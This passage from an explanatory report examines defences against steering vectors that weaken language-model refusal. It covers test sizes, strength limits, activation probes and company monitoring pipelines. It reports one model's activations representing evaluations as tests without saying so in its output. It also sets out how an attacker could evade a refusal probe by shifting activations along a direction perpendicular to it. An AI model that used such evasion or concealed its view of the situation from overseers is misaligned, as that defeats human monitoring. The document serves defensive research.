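A service could also test each vector on harmful requests and reject those that weaken refusal, but a short test would miss many of them. If a vector makes a model comply with 5 percent of harmful requests, close to the average for the random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tried, a test of ten randomly chosen requests would find no failures 60 percent of the time. The service would need 59 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. These figures assume that the test requests resemble the ones customers will send. In those experiments, success in one category of harm barely predicted success in another, so 59 requests about fraud could miss a weakness to requests about weapons.

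The wording of requests also matters. The next table shows how many percentage points the vectors in Li and Kasneci's study added to compliance before and after repair, averaged over the three traits. The medium and high strengths are two and three times the low one.

| Model and requests | Low strength | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, plain requests | 0.6 → 0.2 | 1.4 → 0.9 | 5.2 → 0.8 |
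| Qwen 14B, evolved prompts | 10.2 → 1.4 | 36.7 → 2.5 | 47.7 → 1.4 |
| Llama 8B, plain requests | 0.4 → 0.1 | 8.0 → 0.5 | 24.4 → 2.9 |

At medium strength, the Qwen vectors made one prompt attack far more successful, but a screening test with plain requests would have found almost nothing wrong with them.

A service should also test both signs of a steering vector if customers can choose the sign. Subtracting the original vectors from Llama's activations at high strength hardly changed compliance with plain requests, but it raised the success rate of one prompt attack by 24 points. Adding them raised it by 30 points. An effect that appears with either sign could come from curvature in the boundary or from the rescaling of activations.

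Limiting a vector's strength helps, but a limit on length alone is imprecise because the vector's effect on refusal depends so much on its direction. A limit low enough to stop a vector that points straight along the normal would also rule out most useful steering, and a looser limit would allow that vector. Limiting only the component along directions known to weaken refusal would be more selective. The limit would have to apply to the sum of all the vectors a customer uses, since small vectors in the same direction can add up to a large one.

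### Watching for a shift

The simplest probe computes r · h for a chosen direction r and raises an alarm if the result leaves the usual range. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tests such a probe on shifts that altered images cause in a vision-language model. With the threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms, a probe along the direction of the shift detected it on 91 to 100 percent of 96 new prompts. The probe fired on at most 7 percent of prompts when the image contained only random noise of the same size, so it was responding to the shift rather than to any unusual image.

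That result depends on knowing which direction to probe. Probes along random directions had median detection rates of 6 to 49 percent, depending on the shift, and 6 percent is barely above the false alarm rate. Probes for related behaviours often fired too, because their directions overlapped with the shift's.

The probe based on the refusal direction had a more serious weakness. On unaltered images, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On images altered to make the model comply, the AUROC fell to 0.55 because the perturbation had erased the signal that the probe measures. Flagging unusual values wouldn't necessarily help, because a harmful request that has lost its refusal component looks like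 an ordinary harmless one.

An attacker who knows the probe may also be able to avoid it. Suppose the refusal boundary is flat and the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its normal. Some vector perpendicular to the probe's direction then has a similarity of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, with the normal. Shifting the activation along that vector can cross the boundary without changing the probe's reading, and the shift is only 15 percent longer than the shortest one that would cross. Adding probes leaves fewer such directions, but the detection figures come from shifts that weren't designed to evade the probes, so they don't show how many probes would be enough.

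In a hosted steering service, the provider adds the vector itself, so it doesn't need to detect it. It can run the request through the model once without the vector and apply the probe to that pass. This takes extra computation, but it prevents the steering vector from erasing the signal the probe measures. It doesn't help if a prompt or image erases that signal by itself.

### Activation monitors at AI companies

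Probes appeal to companies because they reuse activations the model has already computed. A separate language model that reads every conversation can double the running cost if it is as capable as the model it monitors, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, while a probe costs almost nothing extra. Combining the two can reduce both cost and errors, since the probe can screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious cases to the slower language model.

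OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its models inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI built these monitors to detect unauthorised behaviour by its models, not activation perturbations, though they might detect the consequences of one.

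Anthropic is developing tools that can detect more than the single property a probe measures. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description. Researchers who used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found cases in which its activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

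In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for other monitors to read. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute urges caution about monitoring in general because many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

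None of these accounts gives a detection rate for activation perturbations aimed at refusal. The *SteeringFrames* figures are more specific, but they come from one open model and a known set of shifts.

### Who controls the computation?

All these defences depend on whoever runs the model. A company that hosts a model can keep them on, and it decides where to apply a correction and how to respond to an alarm.

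The company can also place a corrector after the point where a steering vector enters, but it may then have to adjust the corrector. In the AlphaSteer example, adding the harmless-looking vector (0, 0, 1) to every activation would turn the harmless (3, 1, 0) into (3, 1, 1). The corrector would then push every harmless request partway towards refusal. To prevent this, the company would have to include steered activations when computing the null space, which would leave fewer directions for recognising harmful requests.

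Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out ABD, which is an extra function, or AlphaSteer, which is an extra matrix. These defenses' success rates therefore don't apply when the person running the model wants harmful answers.

But people who download models usually aren't attackers. A business that runs an open model on its own servers controls the computation, as a hosting company does, and can use the same correctors and monitors against its users' prompts. Someone who downloads a steering vector from a stranger has good reason to repair and test it before using it, since the stranger may have tampered with it.

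The model may also come from a stranger who has already weakened its refusals. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) addresses how to recognise such models from their activations. The recipient runs this kind of check on their own computer, so whoever altered the model can't switch it off, though they could try to make the alteration harder to detect.
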